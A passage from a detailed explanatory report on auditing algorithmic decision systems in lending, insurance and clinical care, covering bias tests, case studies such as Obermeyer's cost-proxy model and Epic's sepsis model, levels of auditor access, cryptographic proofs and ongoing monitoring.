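The current model's average has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the monitor would accept an alternative that is 3 points worse. But Upstart would reject it, because it does worse on every test set and a direct comparison leaves little doubt that it is less accurate.

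Upstart's method is better for finding out which model is more accurate, but with enough data it will detect differences too small to affect anyone's business. The accuracy loss that the monitor's rule allows depends partly on how many test sets the company uses, which has nothing to do with how much accuracy a lender can tolerate losing. With five test sets the range was 10 points, but the monitor calculated that with 15 sets it would be closer to 5 points.

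A limit set in advance and based on business results would be easier to defend. Some lenders already do something similar. If they would keep using a model whose performance had fallen by up to 5%, they also accept a fairer alternative that performs up to 5% worse. A lender would struggle to justify rejecting a fairer model over a loss of accuracy it would tolerate in its current one.

The monitor also tested whether small differences in error last over time. It trained a simplified version of Upstart's model and a fairer alternative on older loans. The alternative's error was 8.9 points higher on loans from the same period but only 0.4 points higher on loans from early 2019. This suggests that a small advantage in development can disappear in use. The evidence is limited because the monitor used some later data to choose which inputs to remove and had repayment records only for people Upstart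 had approved.

The parties never agreed on the monitor's rule, but Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024) reports that Upstart adopted nearly all the other recommendations, including the 0.90 threshold. Upstart argued that the rule would reduce accuracy too much, and that it depended on investors who cared a great deal about accuracy. According to a joint statement on Upstart's website, the company offered its own approach, which it claimed could substantially reduce the gap in approvals. The monitor did not verify that claim.

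The monitor warned that if an alternative must match the current model exactly, lenders will rarely adopt one and the testing could become "window-dressing". An exact match is hard to achieve because developers usually tune the current model to score as well as possible on the measure that the alternative has to match.

US regulators had not set a figure either. Relman Colfax noted in 2022 that the OCC's 1997 guidance on credit scoring had encouraged lenders to look for a variable that was comparably predictive but had a less discriminatory result. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) rescinded both that guidance and SR 11-7.

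### Testing insurers' data and algorithms

Insurance models are harder to test because insurers are supposed to charge people different prices according to their risk. Insurers may also buy data with no obvious connection to that risk, such as shopping records. In 2021, Colorado passed SB 21-169, which prohibits insurers from using external consumer data and algorithms in ways that unfairly discriminate against protected groups.

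In September 2023 Colorado's insurance division published a draft test for life insurers. An insurer would estimate applicants' race with a version of BISG that also uses first names. It would then compare racial groups by regression, but could control only for the type and size of the policy and the applicant's age, sex and tobacco use. If the test found a statistically significant gap of at least 5 percentage points in approval rates, or at least 5% in the price per $1,000 of cover, the insurer would have to examine the external data behind the gap.

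The short list of controls avoids the problem in the Apple Card example because an insurer could not hide the effect of credit scores by holding them constant. The draft was also stricter than an impact ratio in some cases. If an insurer approved 88% of white applicants and 82% of Black applicants, the ratio would be 0.93, which passes even Upstart's threshold. Under the draft, the 6-point gap would lead to further testing if it was significant.

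In 2025 the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which coordinates the work of US state regulators, drafted an AI Systems Evaluation Tool, with a trial by several states planned for 2026. The tool is a set of questions for examiners to ask insurers about how much AI they use, how they govern it, which systems are high-risk and what data those systems use. It sets no limit on differences between groups, so examiners could use it to find out whether an insurer tests its models, but they would still need criteria to decide whether the results were acceptable.

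### Language models that judge loan applications

With language models, auditors can return to using fictitious applications. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting*, Bowen, Price and colleagues (2024) took data from real mortgage applications and varied the applicant's stated race and credit score. They asked commercial language models whether to approve each loan and at what interest rate.

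The models recommended more refusals and higher interest rates for Black applicants than for otherwise identical white ones. In one of the main tests, a Black applicant needed a credit score about 120 points higher to have the same chance of approval as a white applicant. The gap was largest for applicants with low scores. When the researchers told the models to make unbiased decisions, the approval gap disappeared and the gap in interest rates shrank.

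As with hiring tools, an auditor should therefore test the model with the operator's own instructions and repeat the test whenever those instructions change. The experiment is weak evidence about real borrowers because the models tested are now old and a lender is unlikely to tell a model an applicant's race, though the model might infer it from a name or address.

Language models also make outcomes analysis harder. A bank can check an ordinary credit model by having it predict defaults on loans from 2019. But a language model built in 2025 was trained on text about the pandemic that followed, including which industries lost the most jobs, so it may predict those defaults much better than it could predict next year's. The safest test is to record the model's recommendations on new applications, leave the decisions to the existing process, and wait to see who repays.

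## How are clinical AI systems audited?

An auditor of a clinical model has to examine what its developers trained it to predict, as well as how accurately it does so. A lender's records eventually show who repaid a loan, but it is harder for a hospital to identify its sickest patients from its records. Those records show who saw a doctor, what the doctor diagnosed and what the treatment cost, and they contain less of this information about people who struggle to get care.

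### Predicting cost instead of illness

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, audited a commercial model that a large US hospital used to choose patients for a programme offering dedicated nurses and extra appointments. The model scored each patient from a year of insurance claims. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th. By industry estimates, tools of this kind score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

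The researchers had the scores and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. They compared patients with the same score, who should have been about equally ill if the score measured the need for care. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same scores.

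The model did not use race. Its developer had trained it to predict the total cost of each patient's care, assuming that sicker patients cost more. They usually do, but care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less on average than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including difficulty getting transport or time off work, lower trust in the health system, and doctors' prejudices.

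Suppose two patients each have four chronic conditions. One costs $10,000 a year, and the other costs $8,200 because he misses some appointments when he cannot get time off work. A model that predicts both costs perfectly will rank the second patient lower.

An ordinary accuracy check would have missed the problem, because it compares predictions with the outcome that the developer chose:

| Patients with similar scores | Black | White |
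|---|---|---|
| Average cost the following year, top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Active chronic conditions, 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

The model's cost predictions were well calibrated for both groups. Comparing false negative rates, which is usually the right test for an offer of extra care, would not have helped either if the auditor defined a missed patient as one who later had high costs, because a sick patient with low bills would never count as missed. The auditor needs a second measure of illness that the developer did not use as the target.

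To estimate how many patients this affected, the researchers simulated replacing white patients just above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients on either side were equally ill. This raised the Black share of patients automatically identified for the programme from 17.7% to 46.5%.

A hospital should not expect a new model to raise Black patients' share of the highest-risk group to 46.5%, because the simulation used the conditions that patients turned out to have, which a model would have to predict. The researchers also trained new models on the hospital's data. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost, and 26.7% when it predicted active chronic conditions. The group selected by predicted conditions accounted for a smaller share of all costs (12.1% instead of 16.5%) but a larger share of all chronic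 conditions (14.8% instead of 10.5%). Which model is better depends partly on whether the programme is meant to save money or to keep people well.

The doctors who reviewed the scores corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made the share 18.3%, and choosing those with the most predicted conditions would have made it 26.9%.

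The researchers contacted the developer only after finishing their analysis. The developer repeated the test on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When the researchers and the developer changed the target to a combination of health and cost, keeping the rest of the method the same, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

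### A step-by-step audit of a fracture detector

Obermeyer and colleagues tested for one kind of fault. *The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) describes a broader search for faults that people may not yet suspect. It adapts SMACTR, the procedure for a company's internal auditors, so that hospitals can also use it on models they have bought.

The worked example is a model that detects hip fractures on X-rays from emergency departments. For up to 10% of patients with a suspected hip fracture, the first X-ray is inconclusive and doctors order further scans. Only about a third of those patients turn out to have a fracture. In *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system*, Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues (2022) compared the model with five radiologists on 400 X-rays from an Australian hospital, half of them showing fractures. They measured performance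 by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen X-ray with a fracture gets a higher score than a randomly chosen one without. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The model reached 0.994 and the radiologists 0.969.

Many studies would have stopped there, but the researchers went on to audit the model.

**Intended use.** The auditor writes down what the model is for and what should improve if it works. Here, doctors would use it to admit patients with fractures sooner and order fewer unnecessary scans. The developers excluded hips with metal implants, which made up 27% of the hip X-rays they extracted from the hospital's archive. A hospital would need another way to handle those patients.

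**Mapping possible failures.** The auditor follows the patient's path through the hospital and lists what could go wrong before and after the model gives its answer. In the hip audit, the auditors scored each failure from 1 to 4 for severity, where 4 meant possible injury or death, and for frequency, where 4 meant several times a day. Auditors can also score how easily staff would notice a failure, but the hip audit left this out because most of the failures would have been hard for staff to notice. Liu and colleagues use the combined scores to decide what to test first, and warn against treating any particular score as safe.

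**Error analysis.** After collecting the data and documents, the auditor looks at the model's mistakes one by one. A radiologist reviewing the hip model's errors found that it had missed some extremely obvious fractures. Hips with abnormal bones or joints, such as those affected by Paget's disease, were also unusually common among the errors. The auditors then labelled all such hips and found that the model's error rate on them was 50%, compared with 2.5% overall.

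An error rate of 2.5% among 400 X-rays is only about ten errors, so the 50% figure must come from 20 X-rays or fewer. That is good evidence of a weakness, but too small a sample to estimate its size well. Liu and colleagues recommend confirming such findings in a larger sample.

In subgroup testing, the auditor compares results by patients' traits, such as age and sex, and by features of the medical task, such as the type of fracture or the scanner. Records often lack the task features, so someone may have to label the images by hand, which can be worth the effort. For example, one model for detecting a collapsed lung had an AUC of 0.87 overall, but 0.94 for patients with a chest drain and 0.77 for those without. Chest drains treat collapsed lungs, so the model did best on patients whom doctors had already diagnosed.

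In **adversarial testing**, the auditor deliberately changes the input to see what makes the model fail. Liu and colleagues cite an audit of a model for detecting COVID-19 on chest X-rays, in which the position of a patient's shoulders and the markers showing left and right could mislead the model.

After an audit, a developer can retrain the model, move its cut-off or narrow its intended use. A hospital usually cannot change the model, but it can require a second reader, exclude some patients or stop using it. It can also agree in advance on a minimum level of performance below which it will switch the model off. For the hip model, the auditors recommended monitoring false alarms in patients with deformed hips, and excluding those patients if the problem proved real. Excluding patients could, however, leave some groups with worse care.

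### Why a good model can fail at another hospital

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tested the hip model on 81 X-rays from Stanford University's hospital in California. Its AUC was still 0.980, but the cut-off chosen in Australia gave very different results there.

AUC cannot reveal this problem because it depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose that at one hospital every fracture scores between 70 and 90 and every healthy hip scores between 10 and 30. A cut-off of 50 separates them perfectly. At a second hospital, different X-ray equipment lowers every score by 30 points, so fractures score between 40 and 60. The AUC is still 1, but the same cut-off now misses many of the fractures, and a hospital that reads only the AUC in a vendor's brochure would have no warning.

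### Finding out which image features matter

Error analysis shows where a model fails but may not show why. A common tool, the saliency map, highlights the parts of an image that most influenced the result. But if it highlights a mole, the auditor still doesn't know whether the mole's colour, outline or texture made the difference.

In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues audited five models that distinguish melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless lookalikes. Two were consumer smartphone apps. For each model, the researchers trained an image generator to alter a photograph just enough to change the model's answer. This produced pairs of nearly identical images, one that the model classed as benign and one as malignant.

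Two dermatologists then examined thousands of images without knowing which answer the model had given, and recorded the differences within each pair. The most common difference was darker pigmentation in the lesion, which dermatologists also use when making a diagnosis. But the models' answers also depended on the texture of the surrounding skin and the colour balance of the photograph. The journal version of the study is *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers* (2023).

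Colour balance is a worrying feature because it can change with the lighting or the camera. The method does not show how many patients would get a wrong answer as a result, but an auditor could find out by photographing the same lesions under different lights and comparing the scores. Another limitation is that the dermatologists could record only differences they could see and name.

The technique requires unusually good access because the researchers had to run the models inside their own software. The developers of some other well-known models declined to share them. The researchers also measured accuracy in the usual way, and none of the five models performed satisfactorily on the only image set that no developer had used for training.

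### Epic's sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, a company that sells health-record software, released a model in 2018 that predicts which patients will develop sepsis. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the model before outsiders had tested it properly.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospitals. These patients had 38,455 stays between December 2018 and October 2019, and sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them. The model's AUC was 0.63, much worse than Epic had reported.

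At a cut-off of 6, the model raised alerts in 6,971 stays (18%). It missed 1,709 sepsis cases (67%) and caught 843, so only about 12% of the stays with an alert involved sepsis. Doctors had already noticed many of those cases. The model identified just 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, the group for whom an alert is most useful.

Epic and the researchers defined sepsis differently. Epic used billing codes, which one of the researchers called imprecise in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic's model also used antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors who order antibiotics often already suspect an infection, so a model can score well by reflecting their suspicion.

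*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that the original model's AUCs elsewhere ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses.

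Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can adjust using its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. It outperformed the original at all four, but the results still varied:

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
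|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Cut-off that catches 60% of sepsis cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

Michigan would have caught fewer cases if it had used Emory's cut-off of 37, and Emory's staff would have had to deal with more false alarms at Michigan's cut-off of 14.

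The last row covers patients who developed sepsis in their first hour, before a blood count was available. Epic advises against relying on the score at that stage, so the researchers excluded these patients. At Michigan, they made up 30% of cases. The cut-off caught 60% of the rest, or about 42% of all cases.

An audit's results also depend on what is counted. In the table, each visit counts as one test, and an alert counts as correct if sepsis follows at any time during the stay. But the model produces a new score every 15 minutes, and at Michigan only about one high score in 69 came within four hours of sepsis. That figure would be more informative to a nurse who has to respond to each alert.

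The researchers compared results by age, sex, race and ethnicity. The model's performance varied with how common sepsis was in each group, and they saw no sign that it was disproportionately worse for any of them. But their definition of sepsis counted only patients who had received antibiotics and a laboratory test for infection, so, like cost, it depends partly on who gets treated. If doctors overlooked sepsis more often in one group, the comparison could miss that difference. The study was also not designed to show whether the model saved lives.

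### Testing a model on a hospital's own patients

Wong and colleagues concluded in 2026 that each hospital should test the sepsis model on its own patients, a practice called local validation. A hospital can first run a model silently, so that staff do not see its scores. Analysts then compare the scores with what happened to the patients, choose a cut-off and estimate how many alerts staff would receive. They repeat the comparison for different groups of patients, and again at intervals after launch, because patients, equipment and treatments change.

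In a 2023 survey of US hospitals, 61% of those using predictive models had tested them for accuracy on their own data, and 44% had tested them for bias (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, *Current use and evaluation of artificial intelligence and predictive models in US hospitals*, 2025). Hospitals were more likely to test if they had high operating margins, belonged to a larger health system or built their own models. The survey relied on hospitals' own answers and does not show how thorough the tests were.

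Auditing requires money, but also people who understand both medicine and data analysis. Liu and colleagues note that few clinicians have been trained in both. The Royal Australian and New Zealand College of Radiologists has recommended that every imaging department appoint a radiologist with the skills to audit its AI systems regularly.

Small hospitals also have too few patients to tell whether a model works well for smaller patient groups. Suppose a hospital has 5,000 admissions a year, 200 of them with sepsis, and its model catches 60% of those cases. The margin of error is about 7 percentage points either way. A group that makes up a tenth of the cases has only 20. If the model also catches 60% of these, the margin grows to about 21 points, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 81%. Small hospitals could pool their results, provided they also checked each hospital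 separately for problems with the cut-off.

Some hospitals also keep using models that have done badly in tests. According to Epic, 95 health care organisations were using the second version of its sepsis model in August 2025, but more than 100 still used the original.

### Auditing language models that give medical advice

A language model can answer almost any medical question, so an auditor cannot compare just one score with one outcome. Researchers instead use the method from the hiring experiments, changing a person's description and keeping everything else the same.

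*Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on 1,000 emergency department cases. Each case had 32 versions, one with no social description and 31 that described the patient as, for example, Black, homeless or rich. The models recommended advanced scans such as CT and MRI more often for patients described as having high incomes. They also recommended mental health assessments far more often for some LGBTQIA+ groups than doctors considered necessary.

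Differences in how an AI system treats people are harder to interpret in medicine than in hiring. A name should never affect a job application, but a patient's age, sex or housing can be a good reason to change the treatment. For example, a doctor might keep a homeless patient in hospital overnight because he has nowhere to recover. The auditor therefore needs doctors to judge which differences are medically justified. Income is one of the clearer cases, since it is not a medical reason to order a scan.

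These experiments used written cases, so they do not show what happens when a doctor reads the answer and decides what to do. Like employers and lenders, hospitals should also test the version they use, with their own instructions.

### What US rules ask of developers and hospitals

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews software that counts as a medical device before a company can sell it. In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance asking developers of AI devices to report performance for relevant groups of patients.

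Retraining a model after approval can require a new submission. Under FDA guidance from December 2024, a developer can avoid this by including a predetermined change control plan in its original application. The plan describes the changes the developer expects to make, how it will test them and what risks they could create. The developer of the hip model, for instance, could plan to retrain it on more X-rays of abnormal bones and specify the error rate the new version must achieve.

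Hospitals also use models that do not count as medical devices, so they need information about these models from the vendor. From January 2025, federal rules required certified health-record software to provide such information for predictive tools supplied by the software's developer, including details of the training data and any tests of validity and fairness. In December 2025, the health department proposed dropping these requirements. A hospital that wants the information should therefore ask for it in its contract.

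A 2024 regulation under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act required hospitals and other providers that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts, from May 2025, to identify patient care tools that use traits such as race, sex or age as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools. A search for tools that use race would not have found the problem that Obermeyer and colleagues found, because the model they audited did not use race. The removal of disparate impact from the health department's Title VI regulations also weakens one legal reason to look for such a problem.

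The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, published guidance with the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, in September 2025. It recommends that hospitals assess AI tools for risk and bias, monitor them in use and report safety problems confidentially. The guidance is voluntary, so it may do little for hospitals that lack the staff or money to test their models.

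## What must an auditor be able to see?

What auditors can see limits what they can conclude. The researchers who tested Humantic AI and Crystal could not examine the products' internal workings. The team that audited pymetrics in 2020 had that access but did not follow real applicants.

### Queries, internals and records

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) sort access into levels. With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs to a system and look at the outputs. White-box access adds the model's parameters and internal calculations. Grey-box access gives some of these, such as the probability that a language model assigns to each possible answer. Outside-the-box access covers the material around the model, including training data, source code, documentation, details of use and the developer's own test results.

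| Access | A question the auditor can answer | A question that stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only (black-box) | Does a CV get a lower score when the name changes? | Did the model reject the CV, or did a separate filter? |
| Some internals (grey-box) | A language model approves two loans. Did it give approval a probability of 98% for one and 51% for the other? | Where in the model does the difference arise? |
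| All internals (white-box) | Which small change to a loan application would turn approval into refusal? | Did the training data leave out people the bank had refused? |
| Surrounding material (outside-the-box) | Did the developer train a hospital's model to predict illness or cost? | Does the version now in use behave as the documents describe? |

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit needs at least the ability to query the system, because queries provide direct evidence about that particular system and work on any kind of model. Queries also carry less risk than deeper access.

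Tests that only query a system can cover only some of its possible inputs. A loan form with 20 yes-or-no questions can be filled in more than a million ways, and there is no limit to the number of possible CVs, so the auditor has to guess which inputs matter. Casper and colleagues point out that without further assumptions, no finite number of queries can guarantee that a fault is absent. A developer who knows the test cases can also change the system's answers to those cases alone. Vadlamani and colleagues cite Volkswagen's diesel scandal, in which cars emitted less during tests than on the road.

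An auditor with white-box access can search for failures more efficiently. Gradients show how much the output would change if each input changed slightly, which helps the auditor find the inputs most likely to cause a failure. The auditor can also check what information the model carries. For example, if a hiring model does not receive applicants' sex, the auditor could train a simple classifier to guess it from the model's internal values. If the classifier does no better than chance, that is stronger evidence that the model treats men and women alike than results from a batch of test CVs would be. If the classifier guesses well, that shows the model carries the information, but not that it uses it.

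Casper and colleagues draw many of their examples from chatbots and image models, where a rare harmful output can matter a lot. For models that score applicants, borrowers and patients, records of real cases have probably mattered more so far. Scores and medical records were enough to reveal the racial bias in the hospital model that predicted cost. An auditor who can query a model and get only one other thing should usually ask for records like these.

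### Who holds the evidence?

The vendor of a hiring tool usually holds the model, while the employer holds the interview notes and later performance reviews. Both may lack data on applicants' race or sex. An auditor who sees only the vendor's files cannot tell who was hired, and one who sees only the employer's files may find a gap between groups but be unable to trace it to the model.

The auditor therefore has to match records person by person. The vendor and the employer could each replace an applicant's name with the same code, and a survey firm could store the applicant's answers about race under that code. The auditor could then join the three files without learning anyone's name. The number of matching records also matters. If 10,000 applicants have scores but only 7,000 have a recorded decision, the other 3,000 may be people whose files no recruiter opened.

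When a product is built on another company's language model, the evidence is split three ways. Davis and colleagues describe an audit of the drug company AstraZeneca in which outside partners had supplied training data and models, limiting what the company and its auditors could examine. Of the 58 documents in their review, only 15 discussed vendors' direct involvement in an audit, and nearly three-quarters relied on internal auditing.

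A deployer has the most bargaining power before it signs the contract, when it can ask for score logs, notice of every new version and the vendor's help with audits.

### Trade secrets and privacy

Companies commonly cite trade secrets, privacy and security to justify limits on outside access, according to *Don't Trust the Process* (Paris, Moon and Guo, 2026). These are real concerns. A competitor could copy a leaked credit model, and a hospital's training data may contain thousands of medical histories. But the objections can also help companies avoid scrutiny. Verma and colleagues note that some companies may deliberately blur who is responsible for what to keep auditors away from their models and data. Casper and colleagues report that Google, while lobbying on the draft AI Act in 2021, claimed there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to its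 source code. They call the claim unsubstantiated.

Other industries have found ways to protect secrets during inspections. The International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries, who visit nuclear facilities. Casper and colleagues suggest that AI companies could similarly let auditors work on their premises, in a secure room that the model cannot leave. Companies could also provide remote access through an interface that runs the auditor's tests on the real model without releasing its parameters. The auditor could first develop those tests on a mock model and dataset. Such an interface is hard to design because some of the information it returns could let an auditor reconstruct the parameters.

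Contracts can reduce the remaining risk. Financial auditors already work under confidentiality terms written for each client. A research data agreement like the one used for the later pymetrics study can protect secrets without giving the company a veto. Casper and colleagues suggest that employees may be more likely than auditors to take know-how to a competitor, since AI companies regularly hire each other's researchers.

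None of these arrangements helps if the company refuses and no law requires it to agree. An outsider who investigates anyway may face a lawsuit, and Verma and colleagues find that regulations give independent auditors too little protection.

### What can a cryptographic proof establish?

With a cryptographic proof, a company can keep its model and data secret while an auditor checks a claim about them. Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, describe a procedure with four steps:

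1. The company publishes a commitment to its training data and parameters, such as a hash, a short code calculated from a file. The code does not reveal the file, and if the company later swaps the file, the code will no longer match.
2. The company proves that training on the committed data produced the committed parameters.
3. An auditor or user requests a calculation, such as the model's approval rates for men and women.
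4. The company publishes the answer with a zero-knowledge proof. This shows that the company did the calculation correctly on the committed files, and reveals nothing else about their contents.

Anyone can check such a proof in about a hundredth of a second. Producing it takes much more computing, but auditing an image classifier cost as little as $108.

A bank can mislead an auditor with a correct calculation. Suppose it proves that its model approves men and women at similar rates on 10,000 applications. The bank could have chosen applications on which the model does well, or it could use another model for its customers. *OATH* (Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi, 2024) addresses both tricks. Each customer's application gets its own commitment, and the auditor later checks a random sample of the bank's actual answers against the committed model. This adds little to the time a customer waits.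 The later audit averages just under ten seconds per query for a model with 42.5 million parameters.

Earlier methods were far slower. FairProof, which tests whether a model treats similar people similarly, needed about four minutes per query for a model with 130 parameters. *Certified but Private* (2026) explains that FairProof's proving time grows exponentially with the number of neurons. *FairZK* (2025) avoids testing individual cases by calculating a limit on unfairness from the model's parameters and summary information about the inputs. It took 343 seconds for a model with 47 million parameters, and many language models are at least a hundred times larger.

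Secure hardware is an alternative for models too large for such proofs. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes audits that run inside a protected part of a computer. Outsiders can then verify which model the auditor tested and under what conditions, and that nobody altered the results.

All these methods have important limits. *OATH* assumes that every application records the applicant's group, so it cannot help a bank that never collected this information. It also checks only the model's answers, not what a loan officer did with them. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure does not protect against manipulated training data. According to *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025), such proofs move trust instead of removing it. The auditor no longer has to trust the company's honesty, but must trust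 the cryptography and the link between the proof and the file it is about.

Proofs also need an exact statement to prove. *Agentic Witnessing* (2026) points out that proofs cannot verify subjective or unstructured properties, which would include whether a refusal letter explains the decision clearly. It proposes that an AI auditor inspect the material inside secure hardware, but the result then depends heavily on how capable the auditor is.

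### Letting the company do most of the testing

An audit can be expensive, for example when doctors have to judge whether a model's treatment advice is safe. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) analyses how a company could do most of the work even if the auditor does not trust it. In a simple version, the company's doctors rate 2,500 answers that the auditor has selected. After the company submits the ratings, the auditor's own doctors rate a random 150 of those answers. If the company had falsified 2% of its ratings, this check would find at least one false rating about 95% of the time.

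Honest doctors also disagree, so Couteau and colleagues' method works only if the auditor's margin for error is more than twice the average disagreement. If the two sets of doctors disagree on 3% of answers, the margin has to be more than 6 percentage points.

Invented patients make the test cheaper still, but the result applies only to them unless the auditor can show that they resemble real patients. Small groups are the weak point. If *τ* is the mismatch between the invented and real populations, and *β* is a group's share of the invented patients, the group's true rate of unsafe advice could differ from the measured one by up to:

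$$\frac{2\tau}{\beta - \tau}$$

With a mismatch of 1%, the limit is about 4 percentage points for a group that makes up half the patients, but 50 points for a group that makes up 5%. A proof of safety for the smaller group would therefore be of very little use.

Paris and colleagues warn that dishonest developers can exploit gaps in technical verification to win undeserved trust, so they want non-technical checks as well. A proof is most useful once an auditor has settled the data, the measure and the threshold, and the only remaining doubt is whether the company ran the calculation on the right model.

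### When does an audit result expire?

A proof or an audit report applies to one version of a system. Couteau and colleagues state that any change to the model, the source of test cases or the evaluation rule requires a new certificate. In practice, a result can also become invalid even if the model hasn't changed.

Changing the cut-off on a hiring test can change its impact ratio, even if the test and the applicants stay the same. Suppose men score 55 on average and women 52, and both sets of scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10. At a cut-off of 50, 69% of men and 58% of women pass, an impact ratio of 0.84. If the employer raises the cut-off to 60 because it has fewer vacancies, 31% of men and 21% of women pass, and the ratio falls to 0.69.

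The people a system assesses may change too. A recruitment campaign can bring in applicants unlike those in the audit, and a new cancer ward can bring a hospital different patients. Vadlamani and colleagues add that people change their behaviour in response to a system's outputs, as when applicants learn which phrases raise a CV's score. Systems that keep learning from new data are especially difficult to audit, because the model itself can change from one week to the next.

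Even rewording a language model's instructions can change its results. The deployer may also depend on a supplier that can update or withdraw the model. Davis and colleagues describe how Belo, an Argentine financial technology company, lost access to Anthropic's Claude without warning, which disrupted more than 60 accounts. If such a company switches to another model, its old audit does not cover the replacement. The audit file should therefore record the exact model version, instructions and settings.

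### Monitoring between audits

Vadlamani and colleagues propose treating auditing as continuous monitoring and intervening when the risk of breaking a rule becomes too high. The deployer of a hiring tool could agree on a plan like this one with its auditor. The figures are illustrative, and the right ones depend on the harm an error would cause.

| What to track | When | What triggers a re-audit |
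|---|---|---|
| Model version, instructions, cut-off and intended use | Before every change | Any change that could alter who passes |
| Applicants' scores and the jobs they apply for | Monthly | The share above the cut-off moves more than 5 points from its level at the audit |
| Selection rates by group, for scores and final decisions | Monthly, for each job | A ratio below 0.8 that chance is unlikely to explain |
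| Staff decisions | Monthly | Recruiters follow more than 98% of scores, or one recruiter overrules far more often than the others |
| Later job performance | Every six months | High scorers no longer perform better than low scorers |
| Complaints | As they arrive | Two complaints that suggest the same fault |

Frequent testing produces false alarms. If a deployer tests one gap every month at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is about 46%. Requiring a *z* of about 2.9 instead of 1.96 reduces the yearly chance to about 5%, but the deployer will take longer to notice a real problem.

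Each trigger should prompt the auditor to repeat the tests whose results it could change. After a change of cut-off, the auditor needs to compare selection rates again but doesn't have to reread the history of the training data. A new model version requires much more review. The plan should also name someone with the power to suspend the tool or return to the previous version while the auditor works.

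### Faults that a model audit can miss

Some faults lie outside the model. According to Stanford Law School's *AI and the Accountability Lag*, the US health insurer Cigna reportedly had a claim-review system that let its doctors refuse claims in batches, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Nobody could have reviewed a claim properly in that time, even if the software sorted every claim correctly. An auditor would find this fault in the records of when doctors opened and closed each claim.

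Davis and colleagues call an audit for such problems a system integration audit, and distinguish three places to look. The first is between the parts of a single system. For example, hospital software might send weights in pounds to a model that expects kilograms. To find such errors, an auditor can run test patient records through the whole system and compare the results with those the model gives when the correct data is entered directly.

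Problems can also arise from how a system interacts with its surroundings, including the staff who use it. An auditor could observe how doctors use a diagnostic score when they decide whom to treat first, or compare their decisions with and without the score.

The third place is between two AI systems, such as when a language model summarises patients' records and a second model uses the summaries to predict risk. Suppose the language model leaves out an important condition in 5% of summaries, and the second model predicts correctly for 95% of patients whose summaries are complete. Each supplier could truthfully report a 95% success rate. But if every omission leads to a wrong prediction, the two models together are correct for only about 90% of patients. Omissions may also be most common in summaries of long records, which often belong to the sickest people.

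Few audits test these connections. Of the 58 documents that Davis and colleagues reviewed, 40 assessed technical performance. Only six assessed whether connected parts were compatible, five whether a process was complete, and four whether it was clear who had authority over decisions. Some audits that claim to cover a system measure only its model, and Davis and colleagues cite DeGrave and colleagues' study of melanoma detectors as an example. When a product relied on a general-purpose model, auditors typically assessed the supplier's model and the finished product separately. The supplier and the product's maker rarely worked together to trace faults between the two.

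An auditor can cross these boundaries by sampling cases where the system failed people, such as wrongly refused claims or missed diagnoses, and working backwards from the staff's decision to the score, the data and the supplier's model. If the supplier will not share its logs, the auditor should report that as a finding, because the deployer cannot fully explain those decisions either.

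## Who carries out audits, and what makes them independent?

When a supplier refuses to share its logs, the client paying for the audit may not want that published. Whether the auditor reports the refusal depends partly on who chose the auditor, who pays, and what happens to an auditor who leaves it out.

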